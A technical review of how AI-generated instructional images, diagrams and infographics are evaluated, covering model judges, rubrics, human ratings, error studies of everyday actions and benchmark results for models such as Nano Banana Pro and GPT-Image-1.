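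Yu and colleagues compared the judge with people on 480 pictures. The judge and people agreed on 94.5% of individual checks and 88.1% of verdicts about whole pictures. The first figure overstates the judge's skill because most checks were easy passes. The published error rates imply that people failed about 21% of the checks, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them 79% of the time. The judge caught 80.2% of the errors people marked, and 92.1% of the errors it reported were real. For every 100 errors people marked, it would report about 87, including seven false alarms, so its scores will make pictures look slightly more accurate than they are.

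### Rubrics written from reference answers

*UEval* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 questions that call for both pictures and text, each with its own rubric, a list of criteria for marking the answer. For the step-by-step guides, the researchers collected good reference answers from sources such as WikiHow and YouTube. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the criteria from each question and its reference answer. People then merged duplicates, added missing criteria and kept only those that every reviewer considered clear and relevant. This left 10,417 criteria, about half of them for images. A model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the answer's score is the share of criteria it meets.

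Each question has its own criteria, so a bread recipe isn't marked by the same general standard as a drawing lesson. The rubrics for step-by-step guides are still fairly general, because a task may have several good illustrations. They typically require each image to match its numbered step and each new image to build on the previous one. To apply these criteria to a tyre change, the judge must already know what a correctly fitted tube looks like. Rubrics for questions with a definite answer are more specific. For example, the rubric for a question about visitors to the Statue of Liberty requires visible evidence of people behind the crown's windows.

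As a check, Li and colleagues marked the reference answers with their rubrics. The text met 96.8% of its criteria and the images met 87.8%. The step-by-step guides scored slightly lower than the other tasks, which the researchers attribute to the judge's difficulty with several images at once. If so, models also lose some marks on these tasks because of the judge's mistakes.

The researchers then had people mark a tenth of GPT-5-Thinking's answers. Their marks matched the judge's on about 90% of criteria, and the two sets of scores for whole answers had a correlation of 0.88. This agreement is good, but it covers only one model's output. Scores for the same GPT-5-Thinking answers to "tech" how-to questions ranged from 45.4 to 74.3 across six different judges, while scores for its answers about landmarks ranged only from 80.0 to 85.5. With the three judges that Li and colleagues recommend,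 the "tech" scores were 45.4, 53.6 and 57.0. The lowest came from GPT-5-Thinking itself, which was the strictest judge of its own answers on all eight tasks. Published scores are therefore hard to compare unless the same judge produced them, particularly for step-by-step guides.

Model judges can also be too lenient about unfamiliar objects. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), researchers used rubrics to label 300 generated images of six kinds of object as appropriate or not. A model judge agreed with people on 78–88% of the images, depending on the object, and was too lenient for five of the six. People accepted only about a tenth of the images of braille notetakers and none of the images of the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat from Kerala. Rejecting every image of these two objects would have matched people's labels more often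 than the judge did, about 90% of the time for the notetakers and 100% for the boat.

Labelled diagrams raise a further problem because the judge has to read small text. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between a Gemini judge's scores and people's scores for 500 pictures. Agreement was strongest on prompts about objects, where most errors were missing features, and weaker where the score depended on correct lettering and fine layout. So a judge might notice that a valve is missing from a cross-section but overlook a label line that stops just short of the part it names.

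### Overall grades from model judges

The simplest way to use a model as a judge is to have it grade the images. Okamoto and colleagues give the vision-language model Qwen3-VL all the pictures and steps of a sequence at once and prompt it to grade faithfulness and consistency from 0 to 10. They keep the lower grade, so consistency can't offset showing the wrong actions. The model also gives a short explanation, but it isn't required to check for particular mistakes.

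Having a model judge grade diagrams directly seems to be less reliable than asking specific questions about them. When Liao and colleagues had experts rank sets of diagrams, the ranking from AIBench's questions had a correlation of 0.886 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.714 for a judge that compared diagrams in pairs and 0.600 for a model judge that graded them directly. The comparison appears to involve only six sets, the original figures and the output of five models, so a small change in the order would alter these correlations considerably.

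Hu and colleagues provide a much larger test of pairwise judging. They collected 1,000 pairs of answers for each of several tasks, including generating images from text, editing images, and producing mixed text and images such as how-to guides. Three people compared each pair without knowing which model produced which answer. Each judge then saw the pair in both orders, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first. The agreement score is the share of these verdicts that match the human majority. The researchers removed ties from the human verdicts, so random guessing would score 50%.

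The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with people on 74.4% of the image pairs, 74.9% of the edits and 76.4% of the mixed answers. GPT-4o, which many earlier benchmarks used as their judge, agreed on 60.3% of the image pairs. Most judges did worst, or close to it, on prompts that required background knowledge. Agreement on these ranged from 46.8% for a small open model to 71.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5 at 66.2%. These percentages are uncertain because there were only 111 such pairs, but the weaker agreement is a concern for instructional images, which often depend on facts that the prompt leaves out.

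People agreed with each other 95.6% of the time, but the gap between people and model judges would probably be smaller on an ordinary mixture of pictures. Hu and colleagues made the test harder for the judges by removing pairs on which nine model judges almost all agreed, and easier for people by removing pairs on which people clearly disagreed or had no clear preference. The judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

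Model judges agreed with people less often when both outputs came from the same model. On image pairs, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 79.7% of the time when the images came from different models and 70.4% when they came from the same one. This matters for systems such as MMPlanner, which generate several candidates for a step and let a model choose. A judge that can tell a strong image generator from a weak one may be little help in picking the one candidate that shows, for example, a valve on the correct side.

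### Human ratings and expert error coding

Automatic measures are usually validated against human ratings, so the quality of those ratings matters too. *RubricRM* (2026) describes mismatched images and wrong preference labels in GenAI-Bench, a collection of human comparisons that researchers use to test judges. For that paper, three experts relabeled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those where all three agreed with the original label. People can also disagree about narrow questions. When Yu and colleagues gave five people the same 288 checks, all five agreed on 82.6% of them.

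Studies of instructional sequences often ask people to choose between two versions. Souček and colleagues asked nine participants which of two sequences followed the steps better, which was more likely to come from the same video as the starting photo, and which showed the task accurately. Participants chose the generated pictures over real video frames in 42% of comparisons on the first two questions and 33% on the third. These percentages show which version people preferred but not whether either was correct, because participants had to pick one even if both showed a part in the wrong place.

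Viewers may also choose the sequence that looks better over the one that shows the right actions. In a similar study with 15 participants, Okamoto and colleagues found that preferences followed their automatic scores for consistency and visual quality more closely than those for step faithfulness. The comparison covers only five competing methods.

In expert error coding, people who know the task record and categorize every mistake in each picture. The basic categories could be the typical failures that Liao and colleagues describe in generated diagrams: missing components, layout errors, invented or incorrect logic, and unclear text. Experts can also record how serious each mistake is, which a simple error count doesn't show.

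The main drawback of expert review is the time it takes. Seven of AIBench's authors spent about 20 minutes per paper, or 100 hours in total, checking the benchmark's questions before anyone looked at a generated diagram. Experts may also overlook different errors, so a careful study would have at least two of them work separately and report how often they agree. Testing whether people do the task better with the pictures requires an experiment with users, even if the experts find every error.

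### Two versions of the inner-tube sequence

Suppose a model illustrates the inner-tube replacement twice. All the numbers in this example are invented. Version A shows the same wheel and workshop throughout, but the valve comes through the side of the tyre in picture 3, and a fold of tube is caught under the bead in picture 4. Version B gets every detail of the procedure right, but the wheel and workshop change from one picture to the next.

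The first measure is consistency, based on how close the pictures are to one another. If every pair of pictures in version A has a cosine similarity of 0.92, the distance is √(2 − 1.84) = 0.4 and the closeness is 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.80. If every pair in version B has a cosine similarity of 0.50, the distance is 1 and the closeness is 0.50. For the second measure, a mechanic applies four checks about the procedure to each picture.

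| Invented result | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-image consistency | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Checks passed | 14 of 16 (88%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Pictures that pass every check | 2 of 4 (50%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| All pictures correct | No | Yes |

Version A is more consistent than version B but does worse on the checks. A cyclist would be better off with version B, despite its distracting changes, because following version A could lead to a burst tube. The results also look very different depending on how the researcher combines the checks. Version A passes 88% of individual checks, but half its pictures are wrong and the sequence as a whole is unsafe to follow.

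### From single pictures to whole sequences

The same problem affects any average over pictures. Someone who follows a procedure needs all the pictures to be right, so the share of fully correct sequences is usually lower than the share of correct pictures. As with the chain of edits, the probabilities multiply. If each picture has a probability p of being correct and errors are independent, the probability that all n pictures are correct is

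P(all correct) = pⁿ

If a model gets 90% of individual pictures right, a five-picture sequence will be entirely correct about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). To get 90% of five-picture sequences entirely correct, the model would have to get about 98% of individual pictures right.

Errors are independent if an error in one picture doesn't change the chance of an error in another. Chained edits break this assumption, and a model that misunderstands how a valve works may also get both pictures 3 and 4 wrong. Such errors tend to occur in the same sequences, so more of the other sequences have no errors.

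In 100 sequences of five pictures, 90% accuracy means that 50 of the 500 pictures are wrong. The number of fully correct sequences could be anywhere from 50, if each wrong picture is in a different sequence, to 90, if all the wrong pictures are in the same ten sequences. If errors were independent, about 59 sequences would be expected to be fully correct.

Yu and colleagues' results show a similar effect within single pictures. In a sample of 50 cases, pictures averaged about 5.8 required checks. The judge agreed with people on 94.5% of individual checks. If its disagreements were independent and each one changed the picture's verdict, it would agree with people on only about 72% of pictures, but it agreed on 88.1%. Disagreements may have clustered in the same pictures, and many would not have changed the verdict because the picture had already failed another check.

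Souček and colleagues average their scores within each sequence and then across sequences, which hides how errors are distributed. A step score of 0.50 could mean that half the pictures in every sequence matched their step, or that half the sequences matched completely and the rest not at all. Researchers therefore need to count the fully correct sequences directly. A sequence should count as correct only if it also has no errors between pictures, such as a wrong order.

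## How well do models depict the steps of a task?

General-purpose models write instructions better than they illustrate them. Their pictures are usually clean and contain roughly the right objects, but the action or its result is often wrong, and few sequences are correct from start to finish. Most published scores are for models from 2025, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced several times. Wu and colleagues ran a more recent test in August 2026, but it doesn't cover ChatGPT Images 2.5, Images 2.6 or Nano Banana 3, which came out later.

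### Illustrated guides

UEval, published by Li and colleagues in January 2026, tested nine models on questions that call for both text and pictures. The how-to questions cover tasks such as drawing a cartoon cat, making banana bread and doing a squat. Each model could show any number of steps. A model judge marked the text and pictures against separate criteria. The table gives the average percentage of criteria that each model's how-to answers met.

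| Source of the guide | Pictures | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers from tutorials | 82.0 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5-Instant | 52.0 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (the original Nano Banana) | 48.0 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.6 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 37.5 | 87.5 |
| Emu3.5 (best open model) | 36.6 | 65.3 |
| BAGEL (open model) | 14.8 | 44.6 |

The judge marked down even the pictures in the reference answers, which accounts for only about 15 points of GPT-5-Thinking's 50-point gap between picture and text scores.

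On the guides, GPT-5-Thinking wrote the best instructions of the four commercial models but drew the worst pictures. This difference isn't visible in the combined averages, which were 62.5 for GPT-5-Thinking and 62.3 for GPT-5-Instant. Li and colleagues conclude that models which reason before answering do much better than those which don't, but GPT-5-Thinking drew worse guide pictures than GPT-5-Instant. It did draw better on questions with a definite answer, which need only one picture, scoring 60.7 to GPT-5-Instant's 53.6.

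The researchers also copied GPT-5-Thinking's reasoning into the prompts of other models. GPT-5-Instant and Gemini 2.5 Flash then drew the inside of the Statue of Liberty's crown more accurately, but BAGEL did not improve. Reasoning may therefore help a model determine what a picture should contain without helping it keep a series of pictures in order. GPT-5-Thinking's text was also more detailed, which may have given its pictures more details to match.

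Many of the mistakes were in the sequence of steps. GPT-5-Thinking labelled both of the last two pictures of the cartoon cat as step 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned a shirt round between steps 1 and 2, then turned it back in step 3. Each picture of the shirt might look fine on its own, but someone following the series would have to guess whether turning the shirt was part of the task.

The judge's instructions were also fairly lenient about actions. A picture could count as consistent with its written step without showing everything the step described. For example, if the step was to raise the handles of a skipping rope and check them against the chest, a picture that left out the check could still pass.

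### Filling in the middle of a process

A model that understands a procedure should be able to work out what happens between its start and its end. *InEdit-Bench* (Sheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models a picture of the start and one of the end, and asked for the stages in between as panels in a single image. For the inner tube, a model would be given pictures of the flat tyre and the finished wheel, and asked to show the steps between them.

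GPT-4o graded each sequence on up to six qualities, including picture quality, consistent appearance and whether each stage followed logically from the last. A sequence counted as fully correct only if it got top marks on everything. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 achieved this in 34 of 203 sequences (16.75%) and the original Nano Banana in 27 (13.30%). None of the other 12 models reached 1%.

GPT-Image-1's image sequences scored an average of 81 out of 100, but only 17% were fully correct. A sequence can earn points for sharp, consistent images even when a stage is missing or illogical, while a slightly distorted object keeps it from counting as fully correct even if the actions are right. The share of sequences that a person could safely follow is probably between the two figures.

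The supplement to *InEdit-Bench* shows where the models lost marks. Each cell below lists GPT-Image-1 first and Nano Banana second. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of change | Consistent appearance (0–100) | Logical progression (0–100) | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps, such as assembly, folding or tidying | 95 / 80 | 64 / 48 | 8 / 5 of 49 |
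| Gradual change, such as a flower opening | 89 / 85 | 74 / 60 | 12 / 13 of 66 |
| Continuous action, such as a long jump | 92 / 93 | 70 / 65 | 11 / 6 of 65 |
| Scientific process, such as cell division | 95 / 87 | 78 / 74 | 3 / 3 of 23 |

Both models got their lowest scores for logic on tasks made up of separate steps, the kind most like ordinary instructions. On those tasks, GPT-Image-1 got its highest score for consistent appearance. It kept the objects looking the same but was less successful at showing how they changed from one state to the next.

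The prompts may explain part of the difference. For continuous actions and scientific processes, the researchers named several key stages for the model to show. For assembly and folding, they asked the model to treat each step as a stage, so it had to infer more of the procedure. A user who already has written steps would be giving the model an easier task.

Results for particular activities rest on very few cases. GPT-Image-1 got two of 14 assembly sequences fully right, one of 13 that involved reshaping something, as in origami, and none of 13 that involved coordinated movement. It did better at arranging objects, getting four of ten sequences fully right. Moving a rigid object may well be easier to depict than folding or bending a flexible one, but these samples are too small to establish that.

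Using GPT-4o as the judge is another weakness, since it often disagreed with people in Hu and colleagues' larger test. Sheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between GPT-4o's scores and rankings by 12 people, but they compared average results for 14 models, several of which could barely do the task. GPT-4o could rank those models correctly and still be unreliable at judging whether a particular sequence was fully correct.

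### Specialised systems

The main tests of InstructionCrafter and CookAnything compare each system only with other diffusion models, so they don't show whether a system built for instructions depicts steps better than a general-purpose model.

Okamoto and colleagues compared InstructionCrafter, which freezes the spatial layers of a video model, with a fully fine-tuned version of the same model. On the ShowHowTo data, InstructionCrafter scored higher on visual quality (0.732 against 0.684) and consistency (0.525 against 0.510), but slightly lower on step faithfulness (0.455 against 0.464). In human comparisons, people preferred InstructionCrafter's pictures 58% of the time for visual quality and 49% of the time for how well they showed the steps. Freezing the spatial layers therefore removed blur and stray subtitles without making the actions more accurate.

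CookAnything's advantage in showing the steps was much larger. On one set of recipes, GPT-4o rated its step faithfulness 8.69, compared with 6.79 for Stable Diffusion XL, the next best system. Zhang and colleagues also asked 53 people to compare it with two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1-dev. The participants chose CookAnything's pictures as the most faithful to the steps 68% of the time, and each of the others' about 16%.

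GPT-4o gave CookAnything 9.27 for showing the right ingredients, while human raters gave it 7.15. Both ranked it first, but GPT-4o rated Stable Diffusion XL above Flux.1-dev (7.51 against 5.93), while people rated Flux.1-dev higher (5.71 against 3.71). GPT-4o had also filled in missing ingredients in CookAnything's recipes before it graded the pictures, so the human ratings are more convincing evidence.

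### An error study of 45 everyday actions

A benchmark score says little about what a user would see. Wu and colleagues examined each output individually and recorded what was wrong with it. They chose 15 everyday tasks that differ in the movements and materials involved:

- **Mostly fine hand movements:** LEGO assembly, crochet, origami, tying shoelaces and wiring a circuit.
- **A mixture of movements:** making a matcha latte, assembling furniture, wrapping a gift, cutting vegetables, packing a box, folding a T-shirt and making a sandwich.
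- **Whole-body movements:** jumping rope, yoga and a tennis swing.

One researcher found a YouTube tutorial for each task, divided it into unit actions and acted them out in front of a webcam. This produced 198 steps, each with an instruction and a photo of the scene before the action. The researchers then picked three steps per task at random, 45 in all.

Each model received the photo and the instruction and had to show the action or its result in that scene. In April 2026 the researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro Image and the video model Veo 3.1. In August they repeated the test with two newer, lighter models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Gemini Omni Flash. Four image requests produced no picture, which left 86 images and 90 videos.

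Two researchers compared every output with the photo and the instruction. They built a list of 27 kinds of error as they went, and could assign several to the same output.

| Result | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with at least one error | 67 of 86 (78%) | 82 of 90 (91%) |
| Errors recorded, April models | 49 | 88 |
| Errors recorded, August models | 69 | 104 |

The August image model made about 40% more recorded errors than the April one. The researchers had replaced a Pro model with a Flash model, which took less than half as long per image, because speed matters for live guidance. The result shows that a newer model is not necessarily more accurate, at least when it is also lighter, but it does not show that the best image models got worse between April and August.

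The 78% also includes any images with only trivial flaws, and Wu and colleagues do not give a separate figure for serious errors. Some of the errors reflect the limits of a still picture. For example, the researchers faulted an image of tied shoelaces because a single final view can't show how to tuck the lace under and pull it tight, a limit that applies to any goal image, however accurate.

A single mistake could also count more than once, so there were more recorded errors than independent mistakes. In the matcha test, the model drew the mixture in the wrong vessel, and the researchers recorded both the wrong object and the wrong position of the drink.

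The study tested three actions per task, too few to rank the tasks by difficulty. All four models came from Google, although the researchers had tried others, including Sora 2 and FLUX.2 Klein, in a pilot. The same request can produce a different picture each time, so the researchers generated two more outputs for one action from each task. The results varied, but some task-specific errors recurred, which suggests that asking again would not always help.

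The prompts were short. In the pilot, the researchers had tried expanding them, marking objects in the photo and outlining the objects automatically, but none of these changes helped consistently. For their later prototype, they wrote much longer instructions telling the image model to count every object against the photo and complete every part of the action. They also told it that the most common error was drawing a used tool twice. They did not measure the accuracy of the prototype's predicted pictures, so it is unclear how much the longer instructions helped.

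### Four families of error

Wu and colleagues sorted the 27 kinds of error into four families. They did not rank them by seriousness, so the last two columns of the table are a judgement based on the paper's descriptions.

| Family | What goes wrong | Probably minor | Likely to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation and grounding | The model misunderstands the instruction or the scene | Tape on a box in a place that the instruction did not specify | A bolt fitted into a joint that the model could not see and guessed wrongly |
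| Action and target state | The picture shows the wrong action or the wrong result | A box moved towards the middle of the wrapping paper but not quite centred | LEGO pieces joined end to end instead of stacked |
| Context and physical coherence | Something else in the scene changes, or the result is physically impossible | Printed markings that vanish from a cardboard box | A paper flap folded into a shape that paper could not take |
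| Presentation and timing | The viewer can't see or follow the important part | Labels and a curved line drawn over a tennis player | Fingers that hide which holes an LED goes into |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Image drew two LEGO pieces end to end, although the instruction was to stack them and leave a two-by-two block of studs uncovered. Ordinary LEGO pieces connect through the studs on top, so pieces placed as in the picture would not hold together. The picture also doesn't show which studs to leave free for the next piece.

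The same model produced the matcha picture, which shows the finished drink in the matcha glass instead of the milk bowl and includes an extra whisk. Pouring the wrong way might do no harm if the glass is big enough, and most people would ignore the whisk. The picture has more recorded errors than the LEGO one but would probably cause less trouble.

Omissions are harder to notice than additions such as an extra whisk. In the jump-rope task, the user had to check the rope's length by raising the handles and seeing whether they reached the armpits or the middle of the chest. The model drew the raised handles but left out the comparison. The picture has no obvious error, but it doesn't help the user judge the length.

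Gemini 3 Pro Image, the stronger of the two image models, sometimes failed to show any change. When asked for an inward fold in the top layer of an origami crane, it returned essentially the same shape. A user who compares this goal image with their own paper will see that they match and may think the step is already done.

Videos can also go wrong by showing too much. In the yoga task, the instruction was to get into a tabletop posture, on hands and knees. Gemini Omni Flash added further adjustments of the body and feet, which made it hard to tell where the instructed movement ended. A sandwich video showed too little, jumping from squeezing out the mayonnaise to spreading it with no transition. Videos have a higher error rate partly because the movement has to be right as well as the objects.

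### Hands, soft materials and tools

The most informative failures involved fine hand positions, materials that change shape, and contact between a tool and an object. In each case, the model could produce a recognisable picture of the activity that didn't show how to do it.

Technique often consists of positioning the hands correctly. When cutting vegetables, the fingers of the hand holding the food should be curled so that the knuckles guide the blade and the fingertips stay behind them. The model drew a hand, a knife and an onion, but did not position the fingers this way relative to the blade. For a crochet instruction that described a hold-and-pinch movement, it drew a hand holding yarn with the wrong grip. A beginner would need the picture to show the grip, because they could already imagine a hand holding yarn.

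Soft materials are difficult for a different reason. A LEGO brick keeps its shape, so the model only has to put it in the right place. Paper, cloth and yarn change shape at every step, and the correct shape depends on all the earlier folds or loops. The model therefore has to keep track of layers that may not be visible in the photo. When the researchers asked for the last fold of a T-shirt, the output showed a long flat garment next to a separate folded one. In another crochet step, the output showed a thumb going through the loops the user had already made, but it also rearranged those loops, so the user could not get the pictured result from the yarn in their hands.

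In a picture of a tool in use, the important part is usually where the tool touches the object. In the furniture task, the model drew a fastening tool that changed into an implausible shape where it met the bolt. A user could still tell that a tool was needed, but not which way to hold it or how it fits the bolt head. The model also got the hidden joints between the parts wrong. Photos of assembly work often don't show these joints, so better image quality alone would not solve this.

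The small counts from Sheng and colleagues fit this pattern, since GPT-Image-1 did better at arranging objects than at reshaping them. But there are exceptions in both directions. For example, the misplaced LEGO brick was rigid and involved no tool. Wu and colleagues warn against treating whole activities as reliable or unreliable, because different actions within the same activity can fail in different ways. In furniture assembly, a model might correctly show where a chair leg goes but not how to tighten it.

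These difficult cases matter more than their number suggests because they are also hard to describe in words. Most people can follow "put the plate on the shelf" without a picture, but they are more likely to need one for a grip or a fold. The study's examples suggest that generated images are least reliable for these actions.

### Why a small error can reverse an instruction

Many instructions depend on whether something goes on top or beside, inside or outside, over or under, and the part of the image that shows this may be tiny. For example, if the contact between two LEGO pieces takes up 60 by 60 pixels in an image of 1,024 by 1,024, a model could draw the other 99.7% of the image perfectly and still give the wrong instruction.

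A large error can be harmless for the same reason. If the whole background changed colour, far more pixels would be wrong, but the user would still know where the brick goes. This helps explain how GPT-Image-1 could score above 90 for both picture quality and consistent appearance yet get so few sequences fully right.

An instructional image can look almost correct and still show a step that would fail. An LED lets current through in only one direction, and its two legs look almost the same apart from their length. A picture with the legs swapped would look nearly identical to a correct one, but the LED would not light. In origami, an inward fold and an outward fold along the same line can look very similar in a photo but lead to different shapes.

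Realistic pictures can make such errors harder to catch. The model drew the familiar table and the colours of the LEGO pieces correctly, which made the incorrect joint easier to believe. To check the joint, the user has to know what the correct one looks like, and someone who knows that has less need of the picture.

Wu and colleagues responded by limiting their prototype to actions that are reversible, are unlikely to cause harm and have results people can check by looking. Stacking plates on a shelf meets all three conditions. If the picture is wrong, the user can see that the arrangement makes no sense and move the plates. Cutting an onion fails the first two, since a cut cannot be undone and the user could cut a finger. Tightening a bolt inside a chair joint may fail the third, because the chair can look finished while the bolt is still loose.

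## How accurate are generated diagrams and infographics?

Diagrams are in some ways easier to generate than pictures of a physical action, because the model doesn't have to draw a convincing grip or a fold in soft material and can leave out most of the scene. Their accuracy depends on a few exact details, such as which part a label points to, how many objects there are, where an arrow ends and how tall a bar is. In tests from early 2026, the strongest models usually got the words right and included most of the necessary parts, but the best model in one large test still made at least one mistake in about half of its infographics.

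### Parts and relationships

Someone who asks for a diagram of a neuron leaves the model to decide what the diagram should contain. *MMMG*, a 2025 benchmark by Luo, Yuan and colleagues (unrelated to another benchmark of the same name), tests this ability with 4,456 short prompts covering ten subjects at six levels, from preschool to PhD. For each prompt, the researchers prepared a graph of what a good picture should show, and experts checked it. The graph for the neuron has nine entities, including the axon and the cell body, and eight relationships, such as depolarization causing the signal to travel.

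OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then examined each generated picture and judged which entities and relationships it clearly showed. The score is

score = readability × (1 − graph edit distance)

Graph edit distance measures how far the graph in the picture is from the reference graph, on a scale from 0 to 1. Readability is 1 for a picture with up to 70 separate visual regions and falls to 0 at 160. A cluttered picture gets a low readability score even if it includes every part.

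GPT-4o scored highest with 50.2 out of 100, followed by the original Nano Banana with 45.7. No other existing model reached 30. GPT-4o's score fell from 64.8 on preschool topics to 38.6 on PhD topics.

Stronger models failed in different ways from weaker ones. Among the low-scoring pictures from Infinity, an open model, 47% were mainly too cluttered or illegible, compared with only 0.2% of GPT-4o's 2,545 low-scoring pictures. About 47% of GPT-4o's low-scoring pictures lacked important entities, and 53% had missing or unclear relationships. For example, GPT-4o drew a tidy diagram of a motor that did not show how energy flows through the motor. The scores correlated well (0.88) with more than 1,200 expert ratings, although Luo and colleagues warn that o3 still struggles to verify dozens of entities and relationships in one picture.

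Physics diagrams gave similar results. *Towards Physics-Faithful Generation of Scientific Diagrams* (2026) tested them with yes-or-no questions about individual physical attributes. The best general models scored just under 70 out of 100 on both overall measures, while Princigram, a specialised system, scored about 76 and 83.

Diagrams of research methods are a different test because the model receives a full written description of what to draw. In AIBench, Liao and colleagues scored such diagrams with multiple-choice questions at four levels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each level and a specialised model's rating of visual appeal.

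| Source of the diagram | Components | Connections | Phases | Overall meaning | Visual appeal (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures from the papers | 83 | 58 | 80 | 79 | 51 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 88 | 75 | 83 | 89 | 55 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 83 | 73 | 72 | 87 | 52 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 66 | 51 | 56 | 78 | 58 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 (open model) | 32 | 29 | 40 | 56 | 56 |
| Code written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88 | 80 | 82 | 92 | 43 |

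Connections scored lowest in every row except Seedream's. Human reviewers agreed that GPT-Image-1.5 made the most attractive diagrams, but about half the answers about its connections were wrong. Qwen-Image-2512's score for components rose from 32 to 57 when a language model first condensed the paper's text into a structured prompt, which suggests that many of its errors came from failing to process a long text.

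Nano Banana Pro's lead over the original figures partly reflects the scoring, since human authors leave out what specialists already know. *PaperBanana* (2026) reports a different test in which Nano Banana Pro scored below the human-drawn figures, with 43.0 for faithfulness on a scale where the human-drawn figure gets 50. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 4.5. Nano Banana Pro was far ahead of GPT-Image-1.5 in both tests, but the results don't show whether it draws these diagrams better than researchers do.

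### Data and quantities

An infographic combines data with text and illustrations. *IGenBench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned 600 published infographics into detailed prompts that included all the data, so the image models did not have to know any facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the results on 5,259 yes-or-no checks. The figures below are percentages of checks passed, except in the last column.

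| Model | All checks | Titles | All data present | Sizes match the data | Infographics with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 90 | 98 | 84 | 86 | 49 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 61 | 95 | 34 | 37 | 6 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 55 | 60 | 38 | 48 | 12 |
| Nano Banana | 48 | 65 | 18 | 31 | 2 |

Each infographic had about nine checks. If Nano Banana Pro's errors had been independent, about 40% of its infographics would have passed them all (0.9^8.8 ≈ 0.40). In fact, 49% did, so the errors clustered somewhat, as they can in instructional sequences. Clustering also explains how GPT-Image-1.5 could pass fewer checks than Seedream 4.5 but produce twice as many flawless infographics.

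The errors could be basic. When asked for a chart of the 15 most visited websites with a bubble for each, Nano Banana Pro drew 16 bubbles, some in the wrong colour. It was still much better than the original Nano Banana, whose infographics almost always contained errors. Both models came out in 2025, so results for an older model can become outdated within a year.

In *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026), three human annotators rated each image for relevance to the prompt, visual appeal, coherence and freedom from visual flaws. When GPT-Image-1 worked from text alone, its information graphics averaged 0.81 out of 1, the lowest of six topics, compared with 0.95 for artworks and 0.96 for photorealistic images. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a wider gap, averaging 0.61 for information graphics and 0.94 for photorealistic images.

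A good-looking chart with wrong data still gets points for its appearance, so a rating of 0.81 does not mean that 81% of the graphics were correct. Recurring faults included pie charts whose percentages did not add up to 100 and legends that did not match the plotted data. GPT-Image-1 did worse when editing an existing information graphic, averaging 0.69, so asking a model to fix one wrong number may be unreliable.

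Counting can be tested more strictly. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Text-to-Image Models for Generating Visual Representations* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces E2V-Bench, a set of prompts for pictures that illustrate simple sums for young children. To illustrate 6 + 7 = 13, a model might have to draw six red apples and seven green ones. The prompts describe the objects and how to group them, and no quantity exceeds 20. A program detects and counts the objects, then checks their colour, position or container. Its results matched people's judgements on all but one of 216 pictures.

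Wang and colleagues tested nine image models, and the best, GPT-Image-1, got 21.3% of the 300 test pictures completely right. Several of the stronger models got about half of the pictures with up to five objects right, but only 20–25% of those with six to ten. In a sample of pictures from four models, 90.4% of the faulty ones had a wrong count. The researchers advise against using such pictures in teaching unless a person has checked them. They tested no OpenAI model newer than GPT-Image-1, so current models may count considerably better.

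### Why a polished diagram can hide an error

A garbled word in a diagram is easy to spot, but a beginner can easily miss a wrong relationship. For example, if the labels "bead" and "rim" are swapped in a cross-section of a bicycle wheel, a beginner may not notice, because both words are legible and correctly spelled and both label lines end on real parts.

*Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) describes errors such as reversed arrows and inhibition drawn as activation. In diagrams of cell signalling, activation and inhibition may differ only in the shape of an arrow's tip. The paper also shows an image in which Qwen-Image misspelled the protein complex mTORC1 as "mTJRC1". Readers can at least tell from that misspelling that the diagram is unreliable. If the spelling were correct and the arrow wrong, the diagram would look trustworthy while showing the opposite of the real effect.

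Missing data are even harder to notice. Seedream 4.5 passed 95% of the checks on titles but only 34% of those on whether all the data were present. A chart with 14 countries looks as complete as one with 15, so a reader would have to compare it with the source to notice that one is missing. In E2V-Bench, one extra apple turns a picture of 6 + 7 into 6 + 8, but the apple itself doesn't look wrong.

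A model's general popularity is a poor guide to its accuracy. GPT-Image-1.5 ranked first on LMArena, a website where people vote for the image they prefer, but Tang and colleagues placed it third for infographics, well behind Nano Banana Pro.

### Medical illustrations

Experts who evaluated medical images found a similar gap between appearance and accuracy, but many of them tested models that are now obsolete. The review *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* describes a study in which Temsah and colleagues found that, of 110 heart images from DALL·E 3, 80.8% were anatomically incorrect or fabricated and 85.2% had incorrect text. DALL·E 3 predates native image generation in ChatGPT, so these percentages should not be applied to current models.

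*Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education* compared images from six generators with control images. Those from DALL·E, Gemini, DeepSeek and Midjourney matched the controls for detail and clarity, but all six generators scored significantly lower than the controls for legibility, anatomical accuracy and showing the right surgical site. DALL·E had the best anatomy score of the six, followed by Gemini and DeepSeek with similar scores. Sharpness would therefore have given patients little indication of whether an image showed the hand correctly.

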